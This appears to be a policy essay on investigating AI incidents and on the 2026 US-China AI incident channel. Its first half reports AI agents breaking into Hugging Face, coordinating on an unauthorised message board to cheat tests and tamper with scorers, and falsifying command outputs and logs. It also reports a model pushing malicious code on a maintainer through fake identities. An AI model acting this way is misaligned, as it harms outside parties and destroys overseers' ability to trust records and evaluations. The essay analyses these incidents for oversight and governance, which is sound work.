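Investigators used some of these methods on two incidents in July 2026. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the second, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Both began as tests of how well models can hack, and nobody had told the models to attack outsiders. No government accused another in either case, so investigators worked under fairly easy conditions.

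### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, having detected it earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, and it named no culprit. It had informed the police and was working with outside forensic specialists.

OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble among its agents since May, according to the technical report that OpenAI later published.

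| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face and in public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing known |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test and advise that it need not stop | Nothing known |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down | Nothing known |
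| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Nothing known |
| 11–13 July | Nobody connects the tests with Hugging Face | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet found its own role | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | The culprit is still unknown |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to a test run, with no visible link to Hugging Face | The culprit is still unknown |
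| 20 July | Staff find evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | Hugging Face learns this from OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns who was responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Outside investigators publish theirs |

The two companies found the link by comparing a few details. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face may not have found or recognised those clues by 16 July. Even on 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the attack only to an autonomous agent system.

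The match was also possible because OpenAI saved the files in the outside account, including the credentials, before removing them from public view. Both companies rebuilt compromised machines soon after finding the intruders, which is sensible defence but can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first.

The entries before 16 July are more embarrassing for OpenAI. Its responders knew on 5 July that agents had gained administrator privileges on an internal system, yet the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were. It concedes, in hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Admitting to missed warnings makes OpenAI's account more believable, but the company is still the source for what its own staff knew. The security firm CrowdStrike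 helped validate key findings, but it was working as an adviser to OpenAI.

Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July, as the security company Elastic noted, and OpenAI gave further details on its blog and at the Black Hat security conference. The public still had to wait five weeks after OpenAI's admission for an outside account of why the agents had done it.

### Six days at OpenAI

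That account came from METR and Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

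The report opens by stating that, except where the investigators noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see what was removed. Still, the statement gives OpenAI a reason to redact carefully, since the investigators could say publicly that it had cut something important.

Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their tests, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from others. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

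The group was much larger than the first reports had suggested. On 16 July Hugging Face could count more than 17,000 events in the attacker's activity log and see that it was using a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but it gave no number of agents. The title of the first entry in the OECD's monitor referred to a single AI agent. A victim's log can greatly understate how many agents are cooperating elsewhere, and here OpenAI had the transcripts that could correct the number.

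The outside team also described the agents' motives somewhat differently. OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking online for the answers to their tests. The outside investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The two explanations are compatible, and some agents did want the answers, but trying to corrupt the scoring is more worrying than looking for answers.

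The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In more than 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, an agent had deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command. The fakes the investigators saw were all easy to spot and seemed to be trials of the technique. Agents also altered some activity logs, but OpenAI produced the transcripts from other logs, and the investigators saw no successful change to those. Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an AI system may try to alter the record of an incident, so investigators would need a copy stored where the system cannot reach it.

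The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation in connection with the attack. It left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good
- the earlier incidents in training, from May onwards
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July

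The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. As a result, they could explain what the agents were trying to do, but not why OpenAI's responders had let the testing continue in June. OpenAI is reviewing its handling of such incidents itself. Six days would have been too short to cover all of this anyway. Greenblatt called the access an excellent precedent, but it would be a better one if the next company, unlike OpenAI, did not choose which week of events investigators could examine.

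### Two reports on the UK institute's test

AISI could easily identify the models in its own incident because it was running the test. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

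In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Before going public, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted.

The difficult question was why the model had done it. Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and in August AISI could not say how far the model had taken them to be fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the incident for a later AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real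 outsider. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. When they asked it directly, it usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. They concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on. The experiment provides stronger evidence than the original transcript alone, because correcting the supposed mistake did not reliably change the behaviour. However, the evidence still comes from simulations, and models sometimes suspected they were in one. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often.

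Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI. According to AISI (2026), the company did its analysis independently, although the two teams shared and discussed their findings. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. Having the same evidence probably kept the disagreements small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 acted outside the test. Adding the single run by OpenAI's model gives AISI's total of ten.

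If anything, Anthropic criticized its model more harshly than AISI did. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company also examined the eight less serious runs, while Järviniemi and colleagues focused on the worst one and then tested eight models in 100 new scenarios.

Anthropic and AISI disagreed mainly about why later models did better in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning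 that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

Järviniemi and colleagues note that they lacked the training information needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic has that information, but it also has the most to gain from a finding that its training has improved. An outsider with access to the training records might be able to settle the question.

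AISI was not a neutral party either, because its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, as it admitted in August. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs its instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution. In its October report, AISI mostly set these points aside to concentrate on the model. Anthropic mentions the open internet access and the missing safeguards in the first paragraph of its assessment. Neither emphasis is dishonest, but the two reports could give readers rather different ideas of who was at fault. In October AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

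### Access by consent

METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI had agreed to show them. AISI had its own transcripts, but it gets the models it tests under voluntary agreements with their developers, as CTech pointed out, so a developer can decline the next request. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, a few weeks after AISI had disclosed the incident with Mythos 5.

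Ticong found no stated reason for the refusal and nothing linking it to AISI's disclosure. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, and by October AISI was using the model in its experiments. But an investigator that needs a company's goodwill has to consider whether an unwelcome report will lose it access to the next model, even if no company ever threatens this.

The terms also change from one contract to the next. For its October review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For a separate inquiry into four other incidents, in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, Anthropic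 agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and conversations with employees who were free to share confidential information. An investigator with that access at OpenAI could have looked into events in May and June.

Those four incidents are also a good argument for outside review, because preparing evidence for METR exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting files for METR, it found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

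Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements, and said it had wanted to disclose quickly.

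Arnold and Llerena have proposed a more permanent arrangement: a US federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine a company or write safety rules. In the Hugging Face case, the main difference would have been who set the limits of the investigation. Such an investigator could have decided that the events of June mattered, asked the responders why they had let the test run, and checked OpenAI's report against its records.

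An agency with legal powers might take longer than the voluntary inquiry, which published its findings 36 days after OpenAI's admission, because a company may let its lawyers argue over each legal demand. The agency would also need people who can make sense of 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, and METR itself brought in a specialist from Redwood. Neither objection is a strong reason to rely on consent alone, since an agency could hire the same specialists and use its legal powers only when a company refused. The limits of its jurisdiction are a harder problem. In the British case, an American investigator could have compelled answers from Anthropic but not from AISI.

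### If the agents had come from a rival country

AISI and Anthropic had worked together before, and their governments are allies. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead belonged to a laboratory in Beijing, Hugging Face's investigators would have found the name of a Chinese server in their records. The style of the attack would have looked damning too because, as OpenAI observed, the agents behaved much like human hackers in a coordinated attack. If the laboratory noticed its own role, it would have had to decide whether to call an American company that had already gone to the police, and it might have needed its government's permission to do so.

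An honest admission might not have helped much, because a state that had ordered the attack could also claim that its models had done it by accident. The best evidence of an accident would be the transcripts, in which agents discuss how to cheat on a test. Investigators could compare them with Hugging Face's 17,000 recorded events, as ICAO's team compared tapes from several countries. A forger would have to invent reasoning for hundreds of agents and make it match a log they might never have seen. That would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible for a state with capable AI models.

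The comparison of credentials would be easier to copy. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link with a few credentials, a server name and an account name, and neither had to open its network to the other. Two governments could do the same within days if each had already named a technical contact. Rivals could also copy the arrangement in which a few readers got full access and a larger group got edited versions, but each side would have to trust the other's readers with material that might help them attack computer systems.

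Governments would find it much harder than Anthropic did to correct a hasty explanation. The company revised its July account about six weeks later, with some embarrassment. A government that first reported a technical fault and then admitted something worse would look as if it had been lying. Moscow looked that way in 1983, when its story about the Korean airliner changed within a week.

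## The US-China incident channel of September 2026 and its forerunners

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It could give each government the technical contact it would need if a laboratory in one country lost control of agents that attacked a company in the other. The two governments already have a hotline between their leaders, a telephone link between their defence ministries and an agreement on regular talks between their armed forces about encounters at sea and in the air, but China did not answer in several crises.

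### The record of earlier channels

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it was a mistake. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. The Americans presumably wanted to say that they had caused the harm but had not meant to, which is the kind of message an AI incident channel would have to carry.

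Hotline calls went unanswered again in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China also had the plane, so a party to the dispute controlled much of the physical evidence, as Moscow did after the Korean airliner was lost.

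The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence ministries, but calls require 48 hours' notice. A call requested when the attack on Hugging Face began might have come through only as the attack ended. Elmgren and Koh report that China left the link dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China never formally suspended the link, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military dialogues, which in Elmgren and Koh's view made the link effectively unusable.

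In each of these cases, China was angry with the United States and showed it by refusing to talk, so the equipment was probably not the problem. Faster procedures and better-qualified staff, the usual arguments for a separate AI channel, would not have helped much.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 has lasted better, though it requires less. Officers meet on a schedule to discuss safety at sea and in the air, so nobody has to answer a call in the middle of a crisis. The agreement did not prevent the Hainan collision three years later. China cancelled these meetings too in 2022, but they resumed in 2024. The most recent took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides reviewed a year's experience with their rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft,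 and chose topics for 2027. These meetings are probably the closest the two countries come to regularly reviewing incidents together.

The US and Chinese armed forces also have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, as Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reported.

Official US-China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an engineer with an urgent question about a model reached a diplomat who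 could not answer it.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle gave neither government a way to check the other's systems or ask about a suspected breach.

### Designs for a bilateral channel

Elmgren and Koh, of the research organisation IAPS, published their provisional design after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They propose a channel only for urgent incidents, defined as discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property so seriously that the event "requires an urgent large-scale response". A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. The cause could be a malfunction, misuse, a break-in or unexpected behaviour. One of their examples is criminals stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them around the world.

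The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts. Governments could not use it to attribute an incident, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would have to deal elsewhere with any incident that was clearly hostile and had been attributed to a state.

These limits would make the channel easier to accept while still allowing governments to share much useful information. In the payment crisis, an American official could report that an agent was inside the settlement software, give the address of the rented machines, and ask whether anyone in China recognised the altered model, all without accusing anyone. The channel would become harder to use once one government began to suspect the other. It would then have to decide whether to keep sending technical messages, and if it stopped, the other side could easily guess why.

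Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are more likely to break down when relations worsen. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, with support from CAISI, the renamed AI safety institute. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI knows the developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, either jointly or with the regulator in the lead. Both ends would then have technical staff, which Geneva lacked.

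Three tiers would govern when and how the governments used the channel. The tiers draw on a distinction by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a regulatory duty. They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that the channel is already in use when a serious message arrives.

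They recommend a standard message template, which could borrow from the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. They accept that neither country has good domestic reporting yet, and that a government that knows little about its own companies' failures could confuse the other. They would start anyway, because building the channel will take time and AI risks are growing quickly.

An older and much shorter plan, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has numerical triggers. A government should report an incident if an AI system causes any of the following:

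- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

The report would go through existing secure contacts within 48 hours. It would describe the failure, its effects, whether anyone had contained it and the planned follow-up. It would also include a model card, a developer's summary of a model and its tests.

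Officials could apply these numbers quickly, but the financial threshold is far too low for an emergency channel. A single fraud using a cloned voice can cost a company more than $200,000, so urgent warnings could get lost among routine cases. The deadline is too long for an agent that is still spreading. The plan would work better for learning from past incidents than for warning about ongoing ones.

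It also proposes that reporting be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and that a joint working group of developers from both countries review the reports. Developers understand the technology better than most officials do, but they would be reviewing their competitors' failures and sometimes their own. Members could step aside when their own company was involved, but their competitors would still review the report. The plan would run through the American institute and its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA.

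A broader design comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing dialogue with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting and reviewing what happened after an incident

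The proposal is modelled on the maritime agreement. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups for military and non-military questions would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that behaves dangerously near a foreign ship.

The fourth function is the closest any of these plans comes to a joint investigation. A review modelled on the maritime talks would probably compare the two governments' accounts of an event without examining either side's logs. That is much less than Annex 13 gives a foreign representative after an air crash, but it would give both governments a scheduled meeting where they could ask questions, and neither would have to make an accusation to get one.

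Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their own design covers definitions, domestic rules and both civilian and military AI, so it is not especially narrow, though introducing it in phases might help. Elmgren also worked on the notification channel, which would complement the dialogue. The dialogue would settle the terms beforehand, officials would use the channel in the first hours of an incident, and the dialogue would review the case later. The governments' September agreement has the same two parts but almost none of the detail.

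### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Elmgren and Koh note that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Unlike an incident channel, which would deal with whatever went wrong, the protocol was meant to stop dangerous models from spreading.

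Nearly four months later, the two sides had still shown little progress in public. When asked on 7 September about reports that AI talks might take place within weeks, a Chinese spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. China called the accusation groundless.

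The talks continued despite this. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, which says that the two sides discussed it.

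Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two countries only to accept that they shared some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Sun thought named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thought the idea was easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but doubted whether the two governments would use it effectively.

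A CNN report published two days before the New York meeting illustrates what the two countries might need the channel for. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, relays the report, which describes an error by American special operations forces in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. An intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realised the analyst's report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

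The commentary cites the closeness of the dates as evidence that this near miss was the direct reason for the channel. This evidence is weak because the governments had been planning an AI dialogue since May, and neither has publicly linked the channel to the near miss. Still, if the report is accurate and the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship and could not have known that a chatbot's mistake had caused it.

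### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, Xi says the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The account mentions continued dialogue but no incident channel.

The channel appeared in the lists of results that followed. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua's Chinese text of the eight points agreed during the visit has the same date and lists AI seventh. The American wording below comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

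| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
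| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The texts are each only a few lines long and agree on substance. In English, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a channel for "AI-related incidents". The Chinese word for incident, *shijian*, means an event and does not imply an accident, so the text leaves open whether the channel also covers misuse and attacks.

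The difference between "SI" and "AI" probably matters little in practice, because the White House uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for the technology in general, and officials on both sides know this. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, and under that definition the channel would cover none of the incidents in the OECD's monitor. In a dispute, a government that did not want to notify the other might argue that a system was too ordinary to count as SI. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

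Beijing has been willing to print the American term. Xinhua's Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in November, apparently keeps each leader's preferred wording. Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*), while Xi refers only to "artificial intelligence".

The earlier American proposal was for incidents that could threaten national security. The published wording has no such threshold, so it could cover much more, or the governments may have postponed setting one. According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government's wording on the AI channel excludes military systems, so it is unclear whether a case like the cargo ship would be handled through that channel or under the memorandum.

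Both governments soon explained that the agreement had not changed their positions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the arrangement followed the American approach, a narrow focus on safety and warnings, more than China's preference for wider cooperation. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither accepted nor rejected this, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Guo repeated that China wants the UN to be the main forum and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through channels such as the AI dialogue.

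### Shenzhen in November

Treasury secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the channel slightly more precisely, as a way for either government to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models.

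That version is narrower than the September texts. It suggests that Washington would report on American models and Beijing on Chinese ones. It would not cover questions from a victim's government. China's public summary did not list the areas of work that Bessent described, so these were American expectations and not yet agreed terms.

As of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. In the agency's fuller Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention the incident channel or a meeting of the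 AI dialogue.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also raises the question, which Lima largely avoided, of how much a human has to do to be "involved". In the cargo ship case, humans were involved at every stage and still almost boarded the ship.

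It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its promised November session and, if so, whether it settled anything about the channel. The Shenzhen meeting may have served as that session, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

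### What the governments have not defined

The agreement commits the two governments to having a channel, but they have publicly settled almost nothing about how it would work.

| Question | What researchers have proposed | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A need for an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh), or fixed numbers of victims, dollars or hours (the bilateral reporting plan) | An "SI incident" or "AI incident"; Bessent adds "serious" |
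| Who answers? | The State Department and CAISI; China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator | Nothing |
| How fast? | Faster than existing hotlines (Elmgren and Koh), or within 48 hours (the bilateral reporting plan) | "Swiftly", in an account of Bessent's remarks |
| What happens next? | Consultation and review (Godek and Elmgren), or study by a group of developers (the bilateral reporting plan) | Nothing |

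Deciding which incidents should trigger a notification is harder than it looks. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, another of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026. This happened during internal training and evaluation, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have said nothing under a test of casualties or losses, because the harm was slight. But Chinese security staff who found an American model inside a government system would be unlikely to think of a training exercise first. For a channel meant to prevent misunderstanding, how hostile an event looks to the other side is at least as important as how much damage it does.

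Neither September text includes a test under which a government should send a message if the other could reasonably mistake the event for an attack. Such a test would be easy to add. Officials would have to guess how their rivals think, which is difficult, but they could do so within an hour, long before anyone had counted the losses.

It also matters who may start an exchange. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face only four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and each government could report only on its own country's models, the channel would have gone unused for those four days. It would have been more useful if Beijing could also send questions that included a server or account name, since those were the clues that finally identified the source of the attack. In the payment crisis, a rule limiting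 each government to its own country's models would not work at all, because nobody knew who was running the altered Chinese model.

Staffing is another gap. Bessent has led for the United States and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, so the channel grew out of economic talks rather than any of the agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggested. It helps that these officials meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but neither is an obvious contact for an emergency in the middle of the night, such as a model copying itself between servers. According to Huxiu's commentary, China had not publicly said who would run its end, and the two sides had yet to settle who decides whether a threat is serious.

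The announced arrangements also leave out companies. The channel's speed will depend partly on how soon companies report incidents to their own governments, and China's deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are much shorter than California's for frontier model incidents.

The governments also have not announced what the recipient of a warning should do. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Test messages would take little effort and would show whether anyone was on duty, whether the translation worked and how long an answer took.

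The governments could also agree to acknowledge every message within an hour, even if only to confirm that someone had read it. Neither would have to explain anything or share evidence. An angry government could still refuse to answer, but the sender would at least be able to tell a refusal from a message that had never arrived.

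## Which arrangements the United States and China could accept

The two governments would give up almost nothing by acknowledging each other's messages. Anything more useful would require at least one of them to reveal something it would rather keep to itself. The possible steps, from least to most demanding, are agreeing on definitions, notifying each other of their own incidents, answering each other's questions, exchanging technical evidence, jointly reviewing incidents afterwards, and giving a neutral investigator access to companies.

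### What each side wants from talks

Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). President Trump agreed to the incident channel later that month but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times).

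Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that even a six-day lead matters. A country six days ahead can use its best model to find and fix security flaws in its own software, while a country six days behind may be attacked through such flaws. By that reasoning, an American warning that described a new way to break into a power grid could give away part of the lead. This is a serious objection to sharing methods of attack, but a warning can give the location and effects of an incident without explaining how to repeat it.

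Others worry that Washington would have to make concessions to get an agreement. To avoid this, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose regular technical meetings instead of negotiations. Experts from both governments would compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would make commitments in exchange for the other's. Export controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to produce some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. McGuire also favours tighter export controls, but thinks these would not rule out cooperation on safety.

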